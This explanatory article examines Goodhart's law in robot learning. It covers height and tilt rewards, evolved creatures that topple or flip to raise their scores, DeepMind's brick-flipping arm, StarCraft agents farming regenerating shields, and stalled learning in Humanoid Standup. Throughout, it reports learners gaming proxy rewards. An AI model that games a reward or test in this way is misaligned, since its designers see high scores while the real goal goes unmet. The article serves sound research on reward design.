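# Goodhart's law in robot learning: when rewards for height and posture come apart from the goal

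## Why robots are rewarded for height and posture

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Engineers who want a robot to stand, walk or lift something have no formula for "standing", so they reward the robot for quantities that a computer can calculate many times a second, most often the height of some body part and the tilt of the torso. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that increases the reward. The robot often learns to stand this way, but sometimes the reward keeps rising while the robot does the wrong thing.

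### Learning to stand by trial and error

In Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, a ready-made practice task for learning algorithms, a simulated humanoid starts on the ground and has to get up and stay up. The algorithm can move the body only by setting 17 torques (twisting forces) at its joints. This is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

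Time runs in short steps. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the body at one step: joint angles, position, velocities. The *action* is the list of torques. A physics simulator takes the two and computes the next state. The *reward* is a single number, calculated afresh at every step from the state and the action. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do, usually a neural network that starts out with random settings. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

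G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% as much.

To learn, the algorithm repeatedly runs the policy with some random variation, compares the returns, and shifts the policy towards the actions that came before higher returns. The designer's goal affects this process only through the reward formula. The formula computes a proxy, which is a quantity that stands in for the goal.

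The reward that matches the goal most closely would be 1 while the robot stands and 0 otherwise. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.humanoid.humanoid_stand*, from ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, defines a reward of this kind by checking whether the robot is standing. When the robot starts on the floor, random torques make it twitch. If no early attempt brings it upright, every return is zero, and the algorithm has no basis for favoring one twitch over another.

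Such all-or-nothing rewards can work when the learner is more likely to succeed by chance. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated tasks for comparing learning algorithms, includes a swinging pendulum with only one joint to control. The pendulum gets a reward of 1 when it is within 30° of vertical and 0 otherwise. For a robot arm that has to carry an object to a target, the suite makes success easier to find by starting a tenth of the episodes with the object already in the gripper or at the target.

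The other way out is a *shaped reward*, which adds pay for partial progress. If the height of the head earns something, then arching the back beats lying still, sitting up beats arching the back, and the algorithm has a slope to climb long before the first success. The cost is that the designer now pays for things that are not the goal. (One special form, potential-based shaping, adds such hints without changing which policy is best.)

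### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Charles Goodhart was chief adviser at the Bank of England, and his law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted a measure of the money supply. Each bank chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a blog, that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he commented that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, and he based it on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. He later told the interviewer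 in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for this throwaway line than for his academic articles.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. She wrote it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities; FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places it on page 308 and connects it with examination performance. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. Hoskin's 1996 version, which the encyclopaedia article *Goodhart's law* reproduces, is "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

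In economics, Goodhart's law works through people's inventiveness. When banks face a limit on one kind of asset, for example, they invent another kind. A robot's learning algorithm has a similar effect without intent, because it tries a great many behaviours and keeps the ones with high returns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that a flawed proxy correlates with the true objective over some range of policies, so increasing the proxy helps at first. Past some point the correlation fails, and increasing the proxy further does harm.

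Head height fits that description well. Among people in a room, a head well above the floor nearly always belongs to someone standing or sitting in an ordinary way. This is true because of how people usually behave, but a learning algorithm that controls 17 or 21 motors isn't limited to the ways people usually hold themselves.

### Measuring height and tilt

A simulator stores the position of every body part, so the height term, the part of the reward function that rewards height, can be computed from the vertical coordinate of the head, torso or pelvis alone. Rewards for the simplest tasks need little else. Tassa and colleagues reward a one-legged hopper for raising its torso to a minimum height, and a two-legged walker for keeping its torso both high and upright.

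Designers choose which body part to measure, and what to measure its height from, to suit the task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) includes a suite of 55 tasks for a simulated humanoid. Upright movement requires the head to stay above a threshold, while low movement rewards keeping the pelvis within a range of heights. Crawling has a target height for a point on the spine. One task defines an upside-down balance mostly by heights, with the feet highest, the head lowest, both above set thresholds, and no movement. On a staircase, measuring height from the ground floor would reward the robot for the steps under it, so the stair task in *HumanoidBench* (2024), a benchmark for simulated humanoids, measures the head's height relative to each foot.

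Tilt takes slightly more work. The usual method looks at the direction of gravity from the robot's own point of view. In the world's coordinates gravity points along (0, 0, −1). If R is the matrix that describes the torso's orientation, the same direction in the torso's coordinates is

g = Rᵀ(0, 0, −1),

and the vertical part of g, with its sign reversed, equals the cosine of the angle between the torso and the vertical. It is 1 for an upright torso, 0 for a horizontal one and −1 for one that is upside down. The direction the robot faces has no effect on it. This quantity is convenient on real machines too, because a robot can estimate the direction of gravity from its motion sensors.

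One weakness of the cosine is that it is almost flat near its peak, so a lean of 10° lowers it only from 1 to 0.985. *PhoneBot* (2026), which describes a low-cost humanoid that reuses smartphones, rewards the vertical part of gravity and adds a sharper posture term based on the horizontal part. The horizontal part grows from 0 to 0.17 over the same 10°. The sharper term is a *gated term*, meaning that it counts only once the robot has gained height.

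### The Control Suite's standing reward

Raw height has no natural end, since higher always pays more. Tassa and colleagues dealt with this through a small function called *tolerance*, which later humanoid projects took over. The designer names a band of acceptable values and a margin. Inside the band the function returns 1. Outside it the value falls off smoothly with distance, and at one full margin from the band it reaches a level that the designer also sets. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* reproduces the function with its default settings, a bell-shaped fall-off and a level of 0.1 at the margin. For a distance d from the band and a margin m, those defaults amount to

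tolerance = 0.1^((d/m)²).

The suite's humanoid has 21 joints, and its standing reward multiplies four such values. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, an adaptation of the original file, gives the numbers:

| Factor | Quantity | Full pay | Fall-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Head height | 1.4 m or more | Bell-shaped, margin 0.35 m |
| Upright | Cosine of torso tilt | 0.9 or more (a lean of up to about 26°) | Straight line, reaching 0 at −1 |
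| Stillness | Horizontal velocity of the centre of mass | 0 | Bell-shaped, margin 2 m/s, averaged over two directions |
| Small control | Size of the motor commands | No command | Down to 0.8 with every motor at its limit |

reward = standing × upright × stillness × small control

The product lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a humanoid that stands perfectly throughout scores 1,000. Because the factors are multiplied, one factor near zero brings the whole reward near zero. If they were added, a robot could still be rewarded for posture while scoring nothing for height.

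The standing factor falls from 0.47 with the head at 1.2 m to 0.1 at 1.05 m, 0.0001 at 0.7 m, and around a trillionth at 0.2 m. The upright factor is much larger, at 0.53 for a torso that lies flat, but the product is still practically zero. A humanoid that starts on its back therefore gets hardly more guidance from this formula than from the all-or-nothing reward. ManiSkill's version avoids this problem because the robot starts upright and the episode ends if the torso sinks below 0.7 m.

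A wider margin is the obvious fix. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), whose robots actually start on the ground, uses the same kind of function, with a band that begins at a head height of 1 m and a margin of 1 m. A head on the floor therefore earns 0.1, and the reward increases as the head rises toward 1 m.

### What height and uprightness leave out

Head height and torso angle describe only two parts of the body, not what holds it up. A robot with its head at 1.4 m and its torso vertical could be leaning on a wall, hanging by its hands, or at the top of a jump.

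Designers have tried to close this gap by changing either the reward or the physics. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, a variant of the Control Suite task, multiplies the reward by terms for a pelvis height of at least 0.84 m, a level pelvis and feet no higher than 0.3 m. However, feet near the ground do not necessarily carry the robot's weight. ManiSkill leaves the reward unchanged and turns off contact between the floor and every part of the body except the feet, so a hand or knee cannot prop the body up. Because this changes the physics, it works only in a simulator.

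The return does partly measure whether the robot stays up. At ManiSkill's rate of 40 steps a second, a leap that holds the head above 1.4 m for half a second gets the full height reward on only 20 steps out of 1,000. But the return doesn't measure balance in the everyday sense, because a stance that the slightest push would topple gets the same reward as a firm one if nothing pushes the robot. The stillness factor partly addresses this. *PhoneBot* goes further, with a stable-stand bonus that requires height, tilt, joint positions and body velocity all to be near their targets, and a penalty for feet that slide while the robot is close to standing.

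Of the things a reward for height and posture leaves out, excessive force is the most likely to break hardware. In the Control Suite formula, running every motor at its limit reduces the reward by at most a fifth, and a robot that flings itself upright makes up the loss as soon as it is standing. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* adds a penalty on joint speed and, in some of its training settings, a heavy penalty when the sideways contact force on any foot exceeds three times the vertical force.

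### Misplaced optimum and stalled learning

Tassa and colleagues say it is surprisingly easy to write a task that is impossible to solve, or one that a learner solves with "cheats". They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until at least one algorithm solved it properly. The two faults can look alike because the robot fails to stand in both cases, but they need different fixes.

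Suppose the reward at each step is the height of the robot's head in metres, and the room has an overhead rail. Standing earns 1.4 a step and hanging from the rail earns 1.6. This is a *misplaced optimum*, meaning the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy is not the goal.

Without the rail, no behaviour earns more reward than standing. The robot might first learn to prop itself on its hands, which earns 0.6 per step. To rise further, it must tuck its feet under its body, which lowers its head to 0.3 m. Most early attempts end in a fall, so it stays on its hands. This is *stalled learning*, in which the learner settles on a lower-scoring behaviour and stops improving even though the goal would score highest.

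With the rail in the room, longer training and a better algorithm only make hanging more likely, so the designer has to change the reward. Capping the height reward at 1.4 m only produces a tie between hanging and standing, but rewarding weight on the feet breaks the tie. Without the rail, the reward already ranks the behaviours correctly, and the designer needs to improve the search, for instance by adding more random variation or starting episodes with the robot half-way up. Changing the reward may also help, though each new term could make the wrong behaviour score highest.

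A humanoid that finishes training kneeling or sitting could have either fault, and a video will not show which. Researchers can tell the two apart by calculating the reward the robot would receive for achieving the goal and comparing it with the reward it receives now.

The comparison has to use the learner's own discount factor, γ. Suppose a robot takes two seconds, or 80 steps, to get up from its hands, with its head at 0.3 m throughout, and then stays standing. With γ = 0.99, rising gives a weighted average reward of 0.79 per step, against 0.60 for staying put, so a robot that stays on its hands has stalled short of the best policy. With γ = 0.98, rising gives only 0.52. Staying on its hands is then the best policy available, and the same height formula that ranked standing first now has a misplaced optimum.

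## Height gained by turning over: evolved jumpers and a Lego brick

A body can also gain measured height by turning over, so a point that began near the floor ends up on top. Two early projects ran into this problem in simulation, one while breeding artificial creatures to jump and the other while training a robot arm to stack Lego bricks.

### Creatures that fell instead of walking

The stories about the creatures come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. Karl Sims and Peter Krčah, who ran the creature experiments, are among its many authors, so the accounts are first-hand. But because the paper collects only surprises, we can't use it to estimate how often they happen.

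Both men used evolutionary algorithms, in which the computer scores each design in a population and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best. The score, called *fitness*, plays the same role as the return in reinforcement learning. The big difference is that these experiments changed the body along with the controller, so a creature could improve its score by evolving a taller body.

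In 1994 Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torques at their joints. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each one by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted on the way down, which kept them moving.

This measure rewarded speed, and height contributed to it as stored energy. If a thin, uniform pole of height H topples without slipping at the foot, its centre ends up H/2 to one side, which over ten seconds is an average speed of H/20 per second. A 4 m pole scores 0.2 m/s, an 8 m pole scores twice that, and neither needs a controller. A random change is much more likely to alter the length of a block than to produce a working gait.

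Sims kept the same score, but before measuring each creature he ran the simulation without friction or motor forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Unstable towers therefore fell before measurement began. A tower on a broad base would presumably stay standing and could tip itself over later, so this doesn't remove all the stored energy. But the change was enough in practice, since the later populations included creatures that shuffled, hopped, or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

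Two other stories about Sims's creatures are easy to confuse with this one. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Sims set creatures against each other in a contest for a cube. Some grew very tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back. He also bred creatures for jumping, and some exploited a fault in the simulator's collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way. Those creatures did leave the ground, and the remedy was to repair the code.

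### Krčah's jumpers

Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to build on Sims's work. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes his algorithm, which evolves the body and the neural network together, starting from very simple structures. Lehman and colleagues report the results of his attempt to breed creatures that jump as high as possible.

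In the first set of experiments, fitness was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that did nothing. If the centre of gravity is half-way up the body, the 15 cm jumper scores 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm, so any motionless tower over 29 cm scores higher.

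Krčah then tried to close the loophole by redefining fitness as the greatest height above the ground reached during the simulation by the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air behind it. The foot had started as the lowest block, so its height set the score.

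The numbers seemed excellent, and the problem was visible only by looking at the creatures. A tenfold jump should prompt someone to watch the video.

### Why one point can rise when the body does not

Take any rigid body, with its centre of mass C and some other point P at a distance r from C. Let θ be the angle between the line from C to P and the direction straight up. Then

height of P = height of C + r cos θ.

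If P starts directly below C, θ is 180° and P is r lower than C. When the body turns upside down, θ becomes 0° and P is r higher than C, so P has gained 2r without C having to rise. Raising C by a distance Δ takes energy equal to the body's weight times Δ. Turning over doesn't require this energy, and for a top-heavy pole, gravity supplies most of the energy for the turn.

The score depends heavily on which part of the body the designer measures, and on whether the measure keeps following that same part as the creature moves. Sims scored his jumpers by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, presumably meaning whichever part was lowest at the time. Krčah's second measure sounds almost the same, but it kept following one block after that block had stopped being the lowest.

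The table compares four measures on three made-up bodies. The jumper is 15 cm tall and leaps 7 cm without turning. The tower is 100 cm tall and does not move. The pole is 70 cm tall with its centre of mass at 60 cm, and it turns upside down without ever leaving the ground.

| Measure (greatest value during the test) | Jumper | Tower | Turning pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of centre of mass | 14.5 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm |
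| Height of the block that started lowest | 7 cm | 0 | 70 cm |
| Height of whichever point is lowest now | 7 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Rise of centre of mass from its start | 7 cm | 0 | 0 |

The last two measures rank the jumper first, but used alone, either can give a high score to a creature that hasn't jumped. A creature that starts flat on the ground and rears up raises its centre of mass. A creature that pulls up its foot as it falls can raise its current lowest point. Suppose the 70 cm pole leaves the ground with no upward speed and spins a quarter turn in 0.2 seconds. Its centre of mass falls about 20 cm in that time, from 60 cm to 40 cm. The pole is then horizontal with all of it 40 cm above the ground, so this counts as a 40 cm jump even though its centre of mass has only fallen.

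A better measure is the rise of the centre of mass after take-off, counted only while no part touches the ground. Once a body is in the air, its own motors can't change the path of its centre of mass, however it spins or folds. The rise is v²/2g, where v is the upward speed of the centre of mass at take-off and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 7 cm jump needs about 1.2 m/s. The test would still need something like Sims's settling period, because a toppling tower could bounce or catapult part of itself upward. No measure protects against simulator errors that throw creatures into the air.

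### The brick-stacking task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) also saw height gained by turning over, this time with a robot whose body was fixed. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on another. They modelled it closely on a Kinova Jaco arm in their laboratory, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. The policy set the velocity of all nine joints. It received the joint angles and velocities, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the "pinch site", roughly where the fingertips would meet. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

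An all-or-nothing reward for stacked bricks got nowhere on the full task, so Popov and colleagues split the task into parts and paid more for each later part. At each step the first line that applies sets the reward:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Brick 1 is stacked on brick 2 | 1 |
| Brick 1 is more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25, rising towards 0.5 as brick 1 nears its place on brick 2 |
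| The pinch site is inside a box around brick 1 | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0 to 0.125, more as the pinch site nears brick 1 |

The two sliding parts use the same curve, 1 − tanh²(wd), where d is the distance still to go and w sets how quickly the reward fades. The curve equals 1 at zero distance and approaches 0 far away. (The printed equation for the second line uses the distance from the brick to the hand, but the text and the definition of the term both make clear that it should be the distance from brick 1 to its place on brick 2.)

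The height term is in the second line. A computer can't easily check for a grasp, so Popov and colleagues used height as evidence of one, reasoning that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it.

While designing the reward, the researchers found agents that flipped the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. They report two other failures from the same period. In one, the reaching and grasping rewards led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

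*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the evolution anecdotes, describes a failure similar to the last one in the computer game StarCraft II. Designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again, when they could have finished the enemy off. In both cases, completing the task meant giving up some of the partial reward, at least for a while.

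### A fixed bonus or pay by the centimetre

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), made the flipped brick a standard example. According to the post, the agent received a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. Most readers will take this to mean that the reward increased with the face's height.

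The reward that Popov and colleagues published instead gives a fixed 0.25 for grasping once the height of brick 1 passes a threshold. No version of their reward increases in proportion to height. None requires the arm to let go either, which would make little sense for a term meant to detect a grasp. The detail that the wrong reference point was the bottom face comes from the blog post, not the paper. The two accounts are consistent if the agent received a fixed bonus once the bottom face was more than 3 cm above the table. The failure happened during design, so the code may have differed from the published formula then, but Popov and colleagues call the reward that failed a grasping reward, and their published grasping reward is fixed.

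The difference matters because the two rules make different behaviour best. Imagine two bricks 3.5 cm tall, ignoring the studs, and take the blog post at its word. A brick turned over on the table has its bottom face at 3.5 cm. So does a brick stacked properly on the other one. A brick placed upside down on top of the other has its bottom face at 7 cm, which is better than either. An agent that only flipped the brick on the table would then have stopped half-way to the best score, and with more exploration it should have gone on to a stranger result. (Drop the condition about touching, and the best behaviour is to hold the brick upside down as high as the arm can reach.)

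With the fixed bonus, flipping the brick earns the full 0.25 from the grasp term. Holding the brick high in the air takes more skill but earns the same amount. If grasping were the whole task, flipping would be optimal under the reward function without achieving the goal, since it earns as much reward per step as a real grasp and probably starts earning it sooner.

But the full task also included stacking, which gave a reward of 1 per step. Suppose the arm flips the brick by step 40 and leaves it there. Leaving out the sliding parts of the reward, it collects 110 × 0.25 = 27.5 over the remaining 110 steps. An arm that lifts the brick at step 50 and stacks it at step 80 collects 30 × 0.25 + 70 × 1 = 77.5. Unless the discount factor is quite low, stacking earns much more. Under the full reward, the flip is better described as stalled learning, because the false grasp brings the agent no closer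 to stacking the brick.

On the training curves, a policy that never stacks can reach at most 75 per episode, or 0.5 per step. Popov and colleagues observe that policies with an average return above 100 reliably do the full task, and a policy cannot reach that return by flipping the brick alone.

### Which measures resist a flip

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face, and its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue brick. We can test these conditions, and a few simpler ones, on an imaginary brick 7 cm long, 3.5 cm wide and 3.5 cm tall. "Reared up" means that the arm props the brick on one of its short edges at 80° to the table.

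| Pose | Middle of bottom face | Rise of brick's centre | Lowest corner | Top face above bottom face? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down on table | 3.5 cm | 0 | 0 | No |
| Standing on end | 3.5 cm | 1.75 cm | 0 | No, level |
| Reared up | 3.4 cm | 2.0 cm | 0 | Yes |
| Held 5 cm up, right way up | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | Yes |
| Held 5 cm up, upside down | 8.5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | No |

Every row passes a 3 cm threshold on the height of the bottom face. The rule about the top face excludes the upside-down brick, but the reared-up brick still passes even though it is still touching the table.

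Measuring the height of the brick's centre works better, because turning the brick over leaves its centre at the same height. Standing the brick on end or balancing it on a corner raises the centre, but for this brick never by more than about 2.5 cm, so it can't reach a threshold of 3 cm above the resting height unless it is lifted. The margin is small, and a longer brick could pass the threshold without being lifted. The threshold must also be measured from the resting height, because the centre of the brick standing on end is 3.5 cm above the table, which would pass a 3 cm test measured from the table top.

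The height of the brick's lowest corner is the most robust evidence that the brick has left the table, because it is zero whenever the brick touches the table, whatever the brick's shape or pose. This height alone doesn't establish that the arm has grasped the brick, though. The lowest corner is also above zero for a moment when the arm flicks the brick into the air, and for as long as the brick lies upside down on the other brick. Checking both the lowest corner and the top-face rule comes close to detecting a grasp that is useful for stacking, and contact sensors in the fingers would help.

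Krakovna and colleagues' second condition, that the two bricks be aligned, rules out all the poses in the table. But it is almost the same as the stacking reward, which the arm could not learn from alone. Making a measure harder to exploit can therefore also make it less useful for guiding learning.

Popov and colleagues' test for a finished stack also ignores orientation, at least as described. It checks only whether a point near the centre of brick 1 is close enough, in all three directions, to its proper place above brick 2. An upside-down brick would be held too high by its studs, but it would fail the test only if the vertical tolerance were smaller than that extra height.

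Whether a flip earns the reward depends on the brick's height as well as the formula. If the brick were 2 cm tall, turning it over on the table would leave the bottom face 2 cm up, short of the threshold, and the wrong reference point might have gone unnoticed until someone changed the brick. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a boat-racing game in which the agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets. They conclude that the designer has to examine the reward together with the whole environment.

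### How the arm learned to stack

Popov and colleagues compared four rewards on the full task, always starting with both bricks on the table. With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. With 0.25 added for a grasp, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With 0.125 also added for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much faster but got no further. It learned to stack only with the full version, which included the sliding reward for carrying brick 1 towards brick 2. This took less than 10 million steps of experience, equivalent to under ten hours on 16 robots.

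They then started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, so the arm could practise stacking without first learning to grasp. This improved the results for all three shaped rewards. Even the version with only a grasp bonus now produced some policies that could do the full task, though the stacking reward alone still failed.

In a final experiment, each training episode started at a random point along the path that an already trained policy took through the task, from near the beginning to a moment before success. With these starting points, the plain stacking reward was enough for every training run to learn a robust policy within 1 million steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. That reward has no grasp term, so turning the brick over earns no reward. The drawback is that the starting points came from a policy that could already stack. Popov and colleagues note that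 a human demonstrator could supply them instead, which would make the method usable on a real robot.

They tested each trained policy on the task itself, from 1,000 random starting positions. The arm grasped the brick in 99.2% of trials, stacked a brick that was already in its hand in 98.2%, and completed the full task in 95.5%.

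## A simulated humanoid paid for the height of its torso

Krčah's pole and the Lego brick gained height by turning over. The Humanoid Standup task from Farama Foundation measures the height of the torso's centre, so turning over gains almost nothing and a high score requires getting off the floor. But the reward rises with every centimetre, so a humanoid that only sits up already receives a good part of it. Published scores suggest that trained humanoids often get little further than sitting up.

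### What the benchmark pays for

The reward at each step is

reward = z/Δt + 1 − control cost − impact cost,

where z is the height of the torso's centre in metres and Δt is a short, fixed time. The control cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The impact cost grows with the square of the contact forces, up to a maximum of 10. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and falling over doesn't end it.

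The formula divides the torso's height above the ground by Δt, the length of one frame of the simulation, although each action lasts five frames. If a frame takes 0.003 s, every metre of height is worth 333 points per step. The formula uses the height itself, not the rise since the last step, so the result isn't a speed and a motionless robot keeps receiving reward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for version 4 of the task, the division is there to inflate the reward a little and speed up learning.

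The reward for height is so large that the penalties for motor use and impact hardly matter. Running all 17 motors at their limit of 0.4 loses the robot 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.27 points, which is what it earns for 0.8 mm of height. The hardest possible impact loses it 10 points, as much as it earns for 3 cm. A humanoid that moves as violently as its motors allow therefore still gains points overall if its torso ends up 4 cm higher.

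### From scores to heights

We need Δt to convert a score into a height, but the documentation is inconsistent about it. The version 4 page doesn't give the length of a frame. According to the version 5 page, a frame lasts 0.01 s and Δt, the time between actions, is 0.05 s, although the page's list of changes describes the default reward settings as effectively unchanged.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) did 100 training runs on version 4 with each of two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The lowest return for an episode was 26,492 and the highest was 216,170. The table converts these returns, and a made-up one of 130,000, into average torso heights by subtracting the constant 1 per step and ignoring the costs.

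| Δt | Return 26,492 | Return 130,000 | Return 216,170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 s | 0.08 m | 0.39 m | 0.65 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.25 m | 1.29 m | 2.15 m |
| 0.05 s | 1.27 m | 6.45 m | 10.76 m |

In version 4, the torso starts 0.105 m above the floor and is at about 1.4 m when the humanoid stands. (The version 5 page lists 1.4 m as the starting height, but also says the humanoid starts on the ground. The figure probably comes from Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a walking task with a similar body.) The torso can't average 2 m or 10 m in height, so the longer times can't be right. If the time is 0.003 s, the lowest return fits a humanoid that lay on the floor for the whole episode, and the highest is also plausible.

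The penalties make little difference because they subtract at most 10.3 points per step. With them included, a return of 130,000 means an average torso height between 0.39 and 0.42 m.

On this scale, lying still at the starting height scores about 36,000, and standing for the whole episode would score about 468,000. No real policy can stand from the first step, but a humanoid that lay on the floor for the first two seconds of a 15-second episode and then stood for the rest would still score about 410,000. The best episode that Tanaka and Mahmood recorded scored roughly half of that, with an average torso height between 0.65 and 0.68 m, less than half the standing height.

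Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the announcement of the current version, says that the best algorithms, including SAC, can solve even the most complex tasks in this family. Tanaka and Mahmood's runs do not support that claim for Humanoid Standup, but they trained PPO for 10 million steps and SAC for only 1 million, and longer training might have produced better results.

### What an average height can hide

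A return of 130,000 could come from a humanoid that sits slumped for the whole episode with its torso at 0.39 m, one that stands properly for 3.3 seconds and lies on the floor for the other 11.7, or one that keeps bouncing up and dropping back. The best episode in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments could include about six seconds of real standing. To find out how the humanoid moved, someone has to watch the video or plot the torso's height over time. Version 5 makes the plot easy because it reports the torso's height relative to its initial position at each step.

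Averaging over training runs can hide failures in the same way. On a different task, swinging a pendulum upright, Tanaka and Mahmood found that 30% of the PPO runs had failed with returns near zero, yet the usual range of one standard deviation around the mean did not extend down to those runs. They recommend reporting percentiles. For Humanoid Standup, they scale the results by the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments, so a score of 100% matches the best episode they saw but does not show whether the robot stood.

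Other researchers scale scores against the performance of an existing policy. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recorded behaviour, including three sets of recordings from this task. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the average return in the recordings. On the set labelled "expert", a method called ACT scored 0.956 and simple imitation scored 0.191.

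A score of 0.956 shows only that the policy earned almost as much reward as the one that made the recordings, not that it stood almost perfectly. Suppose the recorded "expert" sat on the floor and earned 130,000, while random actions earned 30,000. A policy that copied the sitting perfectly would score 1, and one that stood throughout would score 4.4. Omi and colleagues have released all their trained policies, so anyone can measure the torso heights.

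### Sitting now or standing later

Lowrey and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, describe why a humanoid might stop at sitting. Their method, POLO, controls a simulated humanoid that starts on its back and has to raise its root, the reference point of its body, to 1.1 m. Apart from a small control cost, the reward at each step is

reward = 1 − (1.1 − z) while z is at most 1.1 m, and 1 above that,

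where z is now the height of the root. Lowrey and colleagues remark that the difficulty lies in giving up the immediate reward for sitting to get the delayed reward for standing.

The formula simplifies to z − 0.1 below the target. A root height of 0.7 m therefore earns 0.6 and a height of 0.3 m earns 0.2. Suppose that sitting pays 0.6 per step, that the humanoid has to spend k steps at 0.2 while it gathers its legs under its body, and that standing then pays 1 for good. As a discounted average per step, getting up is worth

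0.2 × (1 − γᵏ) + 1 × γᵏ,

and this exceeds 0.6 when γᵏ is greater than 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor that Lowrey and colleagues use, standing wins if k is 68 or less.

If a humanoid could gather its legs under it in 68 steps but stays seated, its learning has therefore stalled. If it would need 69 steps or more, the fault is in the reward, which is highest for staying seated. To tell which fault it is, a designer has to estimate how long the robot would take to get up.

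In POLO a step lasts 0.008 seconds, so 68 steps is only about half a second, which is not long for pulling both feet under the body. But the limit depends heavily on the assumed heights. In general, standing wins when

γᵏ > (sitting pay − gathering pay) / (standing pay − gathering pay).

If the root of the seated humanoid is at 0.5 m instead of 0.7 m, sitting gives a reward of 0.4 and the limit rises to 137 steps, or 1.1 seconds. In Humanoid Standup, suppose the torso is at 0.4 m while the robot sits, 0.2 m while it gathers its legs and 1.4 m once it stands. With the same discount factor, the robot could take 178 steps, or 2.7 seconds, to stand and still earn more than by staying seated. Dividing by Δt doesn't change this limit, because it scales all three rewards equally. A robot that stays seated in Humanoid Standup therefore probably does so because its learning has stalled, unless it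 is very slow to get up or the designer has chosen a lower discount factor.

### How POLO got past sitting

POLO plans each action instead of following a fixed policy. At each step, it tries 120 sequences of 64 actions in a copy of the simulator, combines them with most weight on the better ones, and carries out the first action of the result. This method is called *model predictive control*, and its weakness is that the planning leaves out rewards that come after the 64th step.

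In the example with rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1, a planner that adds up only 64 steps chooses standing if gathering the legs takes at most 26 steps. If it takes 27 to 68 steps, standing yields more reward in the long run, but the planner stays seated because 64 steps are too few to make up for the reward lost while gathering the legs. Lowrey and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a humanoid that, with a short planning horizon, quickly sat up but could not find the sequence of actions that leads to standing.

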